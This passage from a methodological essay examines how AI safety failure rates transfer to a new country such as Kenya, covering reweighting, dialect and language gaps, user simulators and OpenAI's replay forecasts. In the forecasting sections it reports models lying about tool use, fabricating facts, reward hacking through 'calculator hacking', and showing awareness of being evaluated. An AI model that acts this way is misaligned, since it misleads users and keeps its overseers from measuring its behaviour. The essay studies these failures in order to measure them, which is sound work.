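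Jin and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Kern, Stuart, Hill and Green (2016), who found in another multi-site dataset that adjusting for traits gave unbiased estimates when they averaged the errors over sites. The intervals can still be poor. If forecasts are 5 points too high in half the countries and 5 points too low in the rest, the average error is zero, but every forecast is off by 5 points. Such forecasts might be good enough for a company estimating a worldwide rate, but not for one deciding whether to release in Kenya.

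### Estimating the unrecorded shift from the recorded one

Recorded traits may explain little of the gap between two sites and still indicate how large the gap could be. Jin and colleagues compared covariate shift with conditional shift after putting both on a common scale. Write m(X) for the source's average outcome among people with traits X, and s for the standard deviation of Y − m(X), the part of the outcome that the traits leave unexplained. For an average outcome such as an unsafe rate, the two measures are

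conditional shift = (target average of Y − m(X)) / s

covariate shift = √(average over traits of [(target mean − source mean) / source standard deviation]²).

The second formula assumes uncorrelated traits. For a treatment effect, the researchers replace Y with a quantity whose average equals the effect.

In both projects, the conditional shift was smaller in magnitude than the covariate shift for most pairs of sites. Pairs with larger covariate shifts also tended to have larger conditional shifts. This matters because a company can measure the covariate shift before release, but measuring the conditional shift requires outcomes under the candidate in Kenya.

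The earlier example, with unsafe rates of 1% in ordinary chats and 6% in crisis chats, shows how this fits with the welfare-to-work result. Suppose crisis chats still make up 10% of conversations in the sources, but only 13% in Kenya. The share of crisis chats has a standard deviation of 30 points, so a rise of 3 points is a covariate shift of 0.1. Adjusting for it raises the estimate only from 1.5% to 1.65%. But s is about 12 points, because the type of chat does little to predict which individual conversations will go wrong. A conditional shift of 0.1 would therefore change the rate by 1.2 points, eight times as much as the adjustment did.

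Jin and colleagues turn the relation into an interval:

weighted estimate ± covariate shift × s.

In the example, this gives an interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.9%. Across the two projects, such intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much narrower than intervals that allow for the worst possible conditional shift of a given size. If data on other hypotheses exist for the same sites, researchers can use the ratios of conditional to covariate shift found there instead of assuming the conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift. A company could try this with data from earlier model releases.

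The interval is less useful when populations differ a lot. If crisis chats made up 40% of Kenyan conversations, the covariate shift would be 1.0 and the interval would run from zero to about 15%. When failures are rare, the interval is wide relative to the estimate even if the shift is small. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, s is about 3.2 points, so a covariate shift of 0.1 gives an upper limit of 0.42%, more than four times the estimate.

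Jin and colleagues offer a model that explains why shifts in recorded traits can indicate the size of shifts in unrecorded ones. The model divides all possible people into many small, equally common groups, then makes each group slightly more or less common at random. These changes don't favor any feature, so the average of each feature moves by about the same typical amount, measured in its own standard deviations. The recorded traits can therefore be used to estimate how strongly the population has been disturbed. The conditional shift tends to be smaller because some of the variation in the data comes from random assignment, which works the same way at every site.

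The model suits accidental differences between sites that are trying to run the same study, and Jin and colleagues limit their claim to such settings. It doesn't cover a study where one site deliberately recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people, or where researchers change the materials. If researchers force the recorded traits to match, the covariate shift is zero and gives no information about other differences. A company that used quotas to match its Brazilian testers to Kenyan users on age and language would get an interval of zero width, even if the two groups differed greatly in other ways.

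Jin and colleagues checked one dataset of 13 deliberately varied survey panels. The covariate shift again exceeded the conditional shift for most pairs, by a wider margin than before, so the intervals were valid but wider than necessary. Jin and colleagues suggest that researchers who seek variety mostly vary the traits they can record. Kenya could be the opposite case, because its users might match Brazil's on every trait in the logs but differ by mixing English and Swahili, which the logs label as English.

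### Correcting source models with target control data

Those psychology tests did not use the target's control outcomes, which the company has for Kenya. *Transfer Learning for Meta-analysis Under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Abdeen and Ayer, 2026) uses the equivalent data in medicine, the outcomes of placebo patients in the target trial. Its method fits a model to the source and target patients together, then estimates a correction from the target patients alone. A penalty keeps the correction simple, so a small target sample can change a few coefficients but not the whole model.

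If the target has both placebo and treated patients, the method can correct the predictions for both arms. If the target has only placebo patients, the method uses them to choose among the source trials. It keeps a source trial if adding that trial's placebo patients doesn't noticeably worsen predictions for target placebo patients left out of the model's training data. It then estimates the treatment effect from the trials it kept and applies that estimate to the target.

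When the target has only placebo data, the method assumes that sources resembling it on placebo also resemble it in the treatment's effect. Wang and colleagues include a separate error term for differences in effect that placebo data can't detect, and more placebo data doesn't reduce it. In their tests on simulated and partly simulated data, the method was best or near-best when the target had a treated arm. With placebo data alone, it still ranked patients well by how much they would benefit, but the accuracy of the individual estimates depended on how closely the assumption held.

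A good ranking could show the company which kinds of conversation to test first, but it wouldn't give Kenya's unsafe rate. Choosing sources can also give a less accurate prediction than mixing them. In the earlier example, the current model's unsafe rate was 2% in Brazil, 10% in India and 8% in Kenya. If the method kept only India and subtracted its fall of 4.1 points from Kenya's 8%, it would predict 3.9% for Kenya, while the weighted mix gave the correct 4.92%.

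### When later care differs

A trial's result can also depend on what happens after the treatment. Cancer patients whose disease progresses often receive another drug, and access to that drug varies with the country, the year and the insurer. *Post-Progression Treatment Regimes and the Limits of Cross-Trial Survival Transport* (Felizzi and Paracha, 2026) simulates trials of one drug that differ only in who gets the later drug. The first drug had the same effect on progression in all three cases, but among patients with a certain biomarker, the death rate in the treatment arm was 0.97, 1.24 or 1.52 times the rate in the control arm.

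They then carried results from one simulated trial to another after matching every baseline trait. When both populations had the same pattern of later treatment, the estimated gain in survival was off by 0.1 months or less on average. When the patterns differed, it was off by 0.8 to 2.7 months. Four methods, including a doubly robust estimator and a machine-learning one, had similar trouble. Felizzi and Paracha prove that reweighting can't help because the estimate depends only on source data and target traits, so it stays the same when later treatment in the target changes, even though the true effect usually changes.

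An AI company faces this problem if it measures harm to users and its staff intervene after some conversations. Suppose staff in Brazil and India prevent half of the harm from both the current model and the candidate, while the software in Kenya detects only the current model's failures. Felizzi and Paracha's proof doesn't cover a synthetic treatment group, because that method uses Kenyan outcomes, but it would fail here too. The weighted mix of Brazil and India could match Kenya's control arm perfectly, and the candidate would still cause twice as much harm in Kenya as predicted.

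Felizzi and Paracha found that they could recover the right effect once they gave an estimator the target's pattern of later treatment. Hospitals often don't report later treatment in enough detail for this correction. The company runs its own follow-up, so it can record which conversations staff reviewed and what the staff did, and it can make the procedure the same everywhere before the trial begins.

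### Holding out a country from an AI trial

None of these studies involved users of an AI model, but a company can run the same kind of test on its own trials. It should compare the synthetic treatment group's predictions with those from equal weighting, from pooling, and from assuming that the candidate's rate equals the current model's. The earlier figures show that three source countries are too few for this test.

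| Country held out | Candidate's true rate | Prediction with non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1.98% | 3.94% |
| Nigeria | 3.94% | 3.94% |
| India | 5.90% | 3.94% |

The transition assumption is true in all three countries, yet two of the predictions are badly wrong. Brazil has the lowest unsafe rate under the current model and India the highest, so no weighted average of the other two countries can match either of them, and the method puts all its weight on Nigeria in both cases. Only Nigeria gives a fair test, but its rate under the current model is exactly halfway between those of Brazil and India, so a simple average of their results would also pass. The company needs more countries in the middle of the range, at uneven distances from each other.

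A company can also test the method on its earlier releases. If it ran trials of four upgrades in ten countries, it could hold out each country in turn for each upgrade and get 40 comparisons, though far fewer than 40 would be independent. The comparisons would show how often the method beat simple guesses for the company's own models and users, which the microcredit trials can't show.

The results from held-out countries have sampling error too. At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, a treatment arm of 10,000 conversations contains about 10 unsafe ones, and chance could easily make that 5 or 16. The test could therefore miss a prediction that is wrong by a third. The company could run the test on a more common outcome, such as a severity score, but success there wouldn't establish that the method works for rare failures.

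Held-out errors may also understate the error in Kenya, because companies choose where to run trials. They are likely to pick countries where they have staff, many users and graders who know the language. Predicting one such country from the others is easier than predicting a country that was left out because it lacked these advantages. The company can make the test harder by holding out whole regions or language groups, so that it has to predict India, for example, without data from any other South Asian country.

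## Studies that vary the user

Weighting by traits depends on mean exchangeability, which researchers can test without a full trial in every country. They can give different groups of people the same AI model and tasks, adjust for recorded traits, and check whether the groups' outcomes still differ.

### The same shop assistant in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play customers of an online shop who wanted, for example, to exchange a keyboard. The shop's agent was always GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. The agent succeeded if it made exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gave the customer the information requested. Because the study measured task success rather than safety, its results can show whether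 ordinary traits explain the differences between groups of users, but not which groups face more unsafe responses.

Each participant attempted four of 18 tasks, and most groups had about 40 people. In the United States, the researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age bands. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with the AAVE speakers. The gap grew from 8 points among people aged 18–34 to 19 points among those over 55, though the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people.

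Adjusting for age, education, experience with AI, frequency of AI use and task difficulty did not remove the gap. After adjustment, the odds of success were 1.84 times as high for speakers of Standard American English, compared with about 1.6 times before. (The gap need not have grown, because adjusting for something that strongly affects success, such as task difficulty, tends to raise an odds ratio.)

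A company that recorded everything on that list except dialect could therefore badly mispredict the agent's success rate in a new population. Suppose AAVE speakers make up 10% of the source users and 60% of the target users. At the success rates above, the agent would succeed 49.5% of the time with source users and 43.9% with target users, and weighting by age, education and AI experience would miss most of the drop.

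The study can't establish what causes the gap. Every AAVE speaker was Black and every speaker of Standard American English was White, so the effect of dialect can't be separated from that of race or anything that goes with race in America. The agent may not be mainly responsible. When the researchers examined 45 failed conversations with human participants, they attributed 62% of the failures to the user and 24% to the agent. Some participants may have misread the instructions for the role they were playing, a mistake real customers can't make because they aren't playing a role.

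The differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of tasks with Indians, 43.7% with Nigerians and 43.5% with Kenyans, compared with 49.2% for speakers of Standard American English. None of the country differences was statistically significant after adjustment. This result is mildly encouraging for a company that wants to apply Nigerian results in Kenya. But with about 160 conversations per country, the difference between any two countries is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way, so the study could have missed a gap as large as the one between American dialects. The participants were also young, proficient in English and willing to take part in online research, so they may resemble each other more than their countries' populations do.

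### Simulated customers

Recruiting people in a new country takes time, and many benchmarks use a second language model to play the user instead. If this worked well enough, a company could simulate Kenyan users without recruiting any. Seshadri and colleagues compared their participants with customers played by GPT-4o on the same 18 tasks. In one version, they gave the simulated customer a name typical of one of the countries and a home in Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos.

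| Group, aged 18 to 34 | Real customers | Simulated customer | Simulated customer with local name and city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 50.0% | not tested |
| AAVE | 41.0% | 50.0% | not tested |
| India | 46.2% | 50.0% | 55.6% |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 50.0% | 47.8% |

The standard simulated customer has no dialect or nationality, so it scores the same in every row. (The score is exactly 50% because the researchers chose three tasks at each of six simulated success rates, from 0% to 100%.) Like a current model with no failures, this kind of control arm can't supply weights for a synthetic treatment group, because any mix of India and Nigeria would match Kenya perfectly and the match would contain no information about Kenyans.

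Adding names and cities produces differences, but they are unreliable. To match Kenya, the simulated rates give weights of 42% for India and 58% for Nigeria. The real rates would put all the weight on Nigeria, because Kenya's rate is slightly lower than both of the others. Neither set of weights deserves much trust, because the simulated rates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 points between runs and the three real rates are too close together to determine weights from samples of this size.

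Across the six levels of task difficulty, the simulated customers' success rates missed the real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers, so a company could not measure the error once and subtract it for everyone. Some of the error in both figures is probably chance. The researchers sorted tasks by the results of only five simulated runs, so the tasks at 0% included some that had failed by bad luck, and real customers would have done better on those even if the simulation had been perfect. This affects both groups, so it is unlikely to explain why the error was so much larger for AAVE speakers.

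*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, 31 simulators and 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at the start and seldom complained. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct such habits, some of its behaviour became more lifelike, but its average error in success rates on a subset of 50 tasks rose from 18 points to 29.

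Their results also contain the best evidence in favour of simulators. The most accurate simulator's success rates differed from people's by about 10 points across levels of difficulty, while one batch of people differed from another by about 8. A simulator may therefore be good enough for rough comparisons among users like those participants, who were mostly English-speaking Americans.

To use a simulator for Kenya, the company could first test the current model with simulated Kenyans and compare the unsafe rate with the one on record. If the two agreed, it could test the candidate the same way, but it would have to assume that the simulation was equally accurate for both models. That assumption could fail if the candidate's new weakness appears only when users behave in a way the simulator never does. In medicine, for example, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that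 simulated patients don't leave out facts the way real patients do when they don't know those facts are important. It cites a review of 519 medical evaluations of language models, of which only 5% used data from real patient care.

### Recording how people write

The dialect gap does not mislead a company that records dialect and weights by it.

Comparing users' dialects across countries requires a measure that works the same in each one. Seshadri and colleagues asked people which English they used most and kept only those who answered Standard American English or AAVE, leaving out people who reported a mixture or weren't sure. A company can't leave out mixed speakers in Kenya if many of its users there mix English with Swahili. It would need a category for the mixture, and either a question that users answer honestly or software that recognises mixing as reliably in Nairobi as in Lagos.

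Recording race instead of dialect would not be enough. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open-weight models the same sentence-completion tasks and varied either the user's stated race or the dialect of the instruction. With one model, Gemma 3 12B, stating that the user was Black raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating that the user was White. An instruction in AAVE that didn't mention race produced no comparable rise. A company that used race as a stand-in for dialect, or the reverse, would therefore choose the wrong refusal rate. The size of the effect is less informative, because the researchers wrote the dialect prompts themselves and nearly all the "refusals" were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt.

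Sometimes demographic traits matter very little. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 medical cases and gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and gender. Epocrates' summary for doctors, *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, reports no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care. But playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance of such advice to about 57%.

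Weighting these results by race and gender would achieve nothing, but weighting by how people describe their symptoms could matter a great deal. If Kenyans play down chest pain more often than Brazilians do, they will get worse advice. The company can't detect this from its logs, because someone who describes severe pain as mild may write the same message as someone whose pain is mild. To tell them apart, the company would need a later diagnosis or a follow-up survey.

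### The same requests in ten languages

National AI safety institutes, including Kenya's, have tested how changing only the language of a request affects the responses of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The institutes translated English requests in five categories of harm into nine other languages, including Swahili, and human graders marked each response as acceptable or not. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English.

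The requests were translations of each other, so a difference in the kinds of request can't explain the gaps. Inconsistent grading can't explain most of them either, because over 80% of the mismatches with English came from real differences in what the models wrote. A company that weights by type of request therefore also has to weight by language, and it needs a rate for each combination of the two. English wasn't always the safest language. On requests about private information, the safest other language scored about 8 points better than English for one model and 14 points better for the other.

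Recording language creates an overlap problem. Brazil, India and Nigeria have few Swahili speakers, so no weighting of their results can represent Kenyans who write in Swahili. The company would learn more from a trial in Tanzania than from a larger one in Brazil.

The gap between the two models also depended on the language. In Swahili, it reached 31 percentage points in some categories of harm. A company that replaced one model with the other could not safely assume that a change measured in French would be the same in Swahili. The two models came from different developers, though, and successive versions of one model might differ more consistently across languages.

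The institutes later tested AI agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks covered fraud and leaks of private information, and some included attempts to trick the agent into causing harm. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one of the two models behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. No language was consistently safer. Each rate is uncertain by up to about 8 points, and some agents failed because of mistakes in translating their software tools, so these figures are weak evidence that language itself affects safety.

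In the agent tests, AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, generally most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. A grader that is less accurate in one language can make a synthetic treatment group's prediction wrong. In the earlier example, with failure rates of 2% in Brazil, 10% in India and 8% in Kenya, the method correctly predicts 4.92% for the candidate in Kenya. Suppose the grader catches every failure in Brazil and India but misses 40% of those in Kenya. The company would then record a Kenyan rate of 4.8%, give Brazil a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.25, and predict 3.35%. To prevent this, the company should have people grade a random sample of conversations in every country and use those grades to correct each country's rate.

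All of these requests were translations, so they are evidence about how the models handle Swahili, not about what Kenyans ask. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya graded the Swahili responses in the first test but didn't choose the models or define the measures.

### When the grader knows the user

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to lose weight without joining a gym, and it tells both to eat a little less and weigh themselves once or twice a week. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia.

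*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an AI grader's safety scores change when the grader knows the user's circumstances. Professionals in health and finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, including age, income, debt, health and family situation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 48 general questions without seeing the profiles. The grader scored every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for an unspecified user and once for each profile.

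The answers scored about 5 ("safe") when graded without a user profile, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For users with low vulnerability, they scored between 5.1 and 5.8. A grader who imagines a typical user can therefore miss a serious risk to a minority of users.

The two-point drop is probably overstated. The grader's instructions allowed it to take off an extra point for highly vulnerable users, which could account for up to half of the drop, and no human experts checked the scores. The paper's second case is also less convincing than the first. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance, and the chatbot suggests putting it in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues object that the debt costs far more than the savings would earn. But the chatbot recommends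 paying off expensive debt as the next step, so a user who reads on would lose little.

Still, the anorexia case is enough to show why this matters for transport. As with the American crisis line, identical messages guarantee identical unsafe rates only if the grade depends on the text alone. Now let the grade depend on the user's circumstances c as well. Write u(h, c) for the probability that the model's response to input h is unsafe for someone in circumstances c. Then

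Pr(unsafe | h, population) = Σ_c u(h, c) × Pr(c | h, population).

The first term is the same everywhere, but the second can differ between countries even when the messages are identical. If 3% of Brazilians and 9% of Kenyans who ask the weight-loss question have had an eating disorder, and the advice is unsafe only for people who have had one, the unsafe rate is three times as high in Kenya. A grader who sees only text would not detect this difference, even if the Kenyan messages were replayed.

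Local law can change a grade in the same way. In the institutes' multilingual test, Canadian graders assessed the Cantonese responses. One request was meant to test for copyright violations, but it involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada.

These gaps also shrink when the chatbot is given relevant facts about the user. Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts from each profile to the question. For highly vulnerable users asking about money, the average gap between the two grades fell from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9. For health questions, it was still 1.3–1.4 points. Users said they would mention largely the same facts that professionals considered most relevant, though people may be less open in practice than they expect.

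To weight by users' circumstances, a company would need to know the circumstances of a sample of users in Kenya and in every source country, and link them to what those users asked. A national survey could show how many Kenyans are in debt, but not how many of the Kenyans who ask about investing are in debt. The company could invite a random sample of users to complete a questionnaire and let the company grade their conversations. The questionnaire would have to cover health and money, and the users with the most to hide might be the least likely to answer.

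A synthetic treatment group needs less of this information about individuals, but only if the graders knew the users' circumstances when they measured the current model's unsafe rate in Kenya. If they saw only the text, the company would match Kenya on an outcome that leaves out the harm it wants to predict.

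## Forecasts checked against deployed traffic

Comparisons between groups of users show how much results can vary, but not whether a forecast for a new model was accurate. OpenAI has checked its forecasts for several models in its GPT-5 series against what the models did after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains the method, called deployment simulation. OpenAI has the new model respond to past ChatGPT conversations, grades the responses and uses the rate of bad ones as its forecast. The forecast covers ChatGPT's own traffic a few weeks or months later, so the users change relatively little. A company forecasting results for users in Kenya should expect larger errors than OpenAI's.

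### Forecasting GPT-5.4 from GPT-5.2's conversations

To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, the researchers randomly sampled messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2, replayed each conversation up to the sampled message, and had GPT-5.4 respond. GPT-5 then graded the responses in 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment, extremism and unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine cover conduct such as inventing a tool's output, promising to work in the background, or remarking in private reasoning that the model is being tested.

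After GPT-5.4 was released, the researchers ran the same graders on about 700,000 real conversations from its second and third weeks of use. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The whole study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results come from these later forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two mistakes in the figures used to check the forecasts, and both corrections made their method look worse.

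Two simpler forecasts were compared with the simulation. One uses the previous model's real rates as the prediction for the new model. The other uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", conversations the company picked because they had made earlier models misbehave. Those prompts cover nine of the harmful-content categories.

### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

Nine categories across three releases gave 27 comparisons, and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Four of the 13 were for GPT-5.4, the only release with blinded forecasts, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in all four.

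Without extremism, the simulation's lead over the challenging-prompt baseline is smaller, with 9 out of 10 forecasts correct against 7 out of 10. Extremism accounted for three of the baseline's six misses, because no model failed any of the test prompts in that category and the baseline therefore predicted no change every time. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the baseline 9 times, about as often as a coin toss. Those errors matter less, because a company rarely bases a release decision on a rate that hardly moves.

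### Predicting the rate itself

The rates were harder to forecast than the direction. The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
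| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The strongest evidence for the method is in the first row, where lies about tools more than tripled between the two models and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly. For fabricated facts (statements that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue), the replay predicted a large fall, but the rate rose.

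Across all three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Copying the old rates would also have given a median error of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4.

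The registered test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. For a forecast p, and K failures in N responses, the score is

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation beat the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the study found no overall gain over assuming that nothing would change. Against the challenging prompts, it won in six of nine categories and had the better average (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat that second result as confirmatory, since they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they had registered before the release beat neither baseline by a statistically significant margin.

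A few common failures largely determine this score. Underestimating or overestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 affected it more than an error of a factor of 21 on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were nine times as common. Judged by the ratio between forecast and real rate, the simulation was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

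Harassment illustrates a fault that a company could partly correct. Replaying GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6, but its real rate was about 56, so the replay was already undercounting harassment before GPT-5.4. The replayed rate fell by 3% between the two models, from 37.6 to 36.5. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate gives 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original forecast was. This correction carries over a ratio between models instead of a rate. Across the nine categories with published figures, it would have cut the typical error only from about 1.5 to 1.4, and it would have made the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse.

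### Calculator hacking and imperfect replay

The largest miss was on what OpenAI named calculator hacking, a failure that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used ChatGPT's web search browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training but isn't what the developers wanted. A user who believes the model has searched may trust the answer more than it deserves.

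For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since a perfect replay of 100,000 messages would contain about 35 cases. GPT-5.4's users may have asked for different things than GPT-5.2's users, or the replay may not have reproduced the live service.

The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to separate errors caused by the replay from errors caused by the change in conversations. Comparing this second replay with GPT-5.4's real rate isolates the replay errors, because both use the same conversations. Comparing it with the replay on GPT-5.2's conversations isolates the effect of the change in conversations, because both use the same model and replay software.

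In a hypothetical example, the real rate is 20, replaying the new model's conversations gives 10, and replaying the old model's conversations gives 15. Replaying halves the rate and using the older conversations raises it by half, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of only 1.33. A forecast can therefore be fairly accurate because two larger errors partly cancel.

In OpenAI's data, the worst errors, including the one on calculator hacking, came mainly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating the replayed responses with different software from the live service, which they have since changed. They don't say exactly why this suppressed calculator hacking, but calculator hacking involves misusing a browser, so it is plausibly sensitive to how the replay handles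 the browser.

The factor of 2.5 is more relevant to Kenya than the factor of 21, because better engineering won't remove it. It arose between users of the same product about two months apart, and users in a new country could easily differ more. But part of it may come from the stored conversations, which contain GPT-5.2's earlier replies. GPT-5.4 may respond differently when the earlier replies are its own.

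Before a release, a company can measure replay error by replaying the current model on its own traffic and comparing the result with that model's real rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this comparison for GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2 for harmful content, where the errors were mostly consistent with chance, and 1.5 for misaligned conduct, where several were too large for chance. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software since making them. The same card reports no calculator hacking in replays of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. This is only moderately reassuring, because the older replay had missed about 95% of the cases in GPT-5.4.

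Replay is hardest when the model uses tools, because the files and websites it used have changed since the original conversation. For coding agents, OpenAI has a second language model simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 tasks from its own employees, using another model to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. That model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. The rate rose to 49.5% once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to outside services.

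A replay that convinces one model may be less convincing to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a replay will underestimate its failures even if the messages come from the right users. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, and the gap was slightly larger in tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, so suspicion of a test probably doesn't explain Astra's better result.

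### Different weeks, same model

Failure rates also varied from week to week while the same model was deployed. For the typical category, this weekly variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, but for the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. OpenAI was also updating the system prompt and other settings during these weeks, so users didn't necessarily cause the weekly variation.

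A company that uses weights should therefore measure every country in the same weeks. Suppose the current model fails in 2% of conversations in Brazil, 10% in India and 8% in Kenya, as in the earlier example, but the company measures Kenya in a quiet month, when the rate is only 5.3%. It would then give Brazil a weight of 0.58 instead of 0.25 and predict a 3.6% failure rate for the candidate instead of 4.9%. The company would mistake an effect of timing for a difference between Kenyans and Indians.

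### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

The part of OpenAI's study closest to a real change of population uses WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. OpenAI replayed 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

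Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, which is above chance but too unreliable to base a release decision on. Still, they were surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were two or three years old and came from volunteers using much weaker models.

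In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a wider comparison with five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the forecasts were off by at most a factor of 11. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Few resembled the long tasks with tools that people now give to chat assistants.

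In the six categories most closely tied to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. The exact multiple is unreliable, because the same post gives an average error of only 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, and a raw average can become very large if WildChat produces almost no cases of a failure. The finding that agent-related failures carry over less well is more reliable, since it also appears in a second measure that allows for small counts.

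WildChat can't isolate the effect of having different users. Its conversations also differ in date, available tools and the older models' replies, and both averages include the faults of the replay. The comparison does show that using the same model weights, the same grading procedure and real human messages isn't enough to recover a rate if the conversations come from a different mix.

### Reweighting WildChat

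Neither the paper nor Sheahan and Carroll reports trying to reweight WildChat towards current traffic. OpenAI has the data to try it, and the result would be the most direct evidence so far on whether weighting works for chat models.

The company would describe each conversation by features that exist before the model responds, such as language, topic, length, number of turns and whether the request needs arithmetic or a search. It would weight the WildChat conversations to match the production mix of these features, then compare the weighted failure rate with the rate from replaying production conversations through the same model. Both rates would come from replays because a comparison with the live rate would reintroduce errors from the replay. The gap between the two unweighted replay rates would then come only from differences in the conversations, and the company could measure how much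 of that gap the weights removed.

In the multi-site trials in psychology and job training, adjusting for recorded traits explained little of the difference between sites. Adjustment could work better for chat models, because their responses depend on the text and these features describe the text. But weighting can't add conversations of a kind that WildChat barely contains. If tasks with tools made up 20% of current traffic and 2% of WildChat, each tool conversation would need a weight of 10, and the effective sample size would fall from 100,000 to about 38,000. The 2,000 tool conversations would represent a fifth of all traffic, yet at a failure rate of 35 per 100,000 they would probably contain one failure or none.

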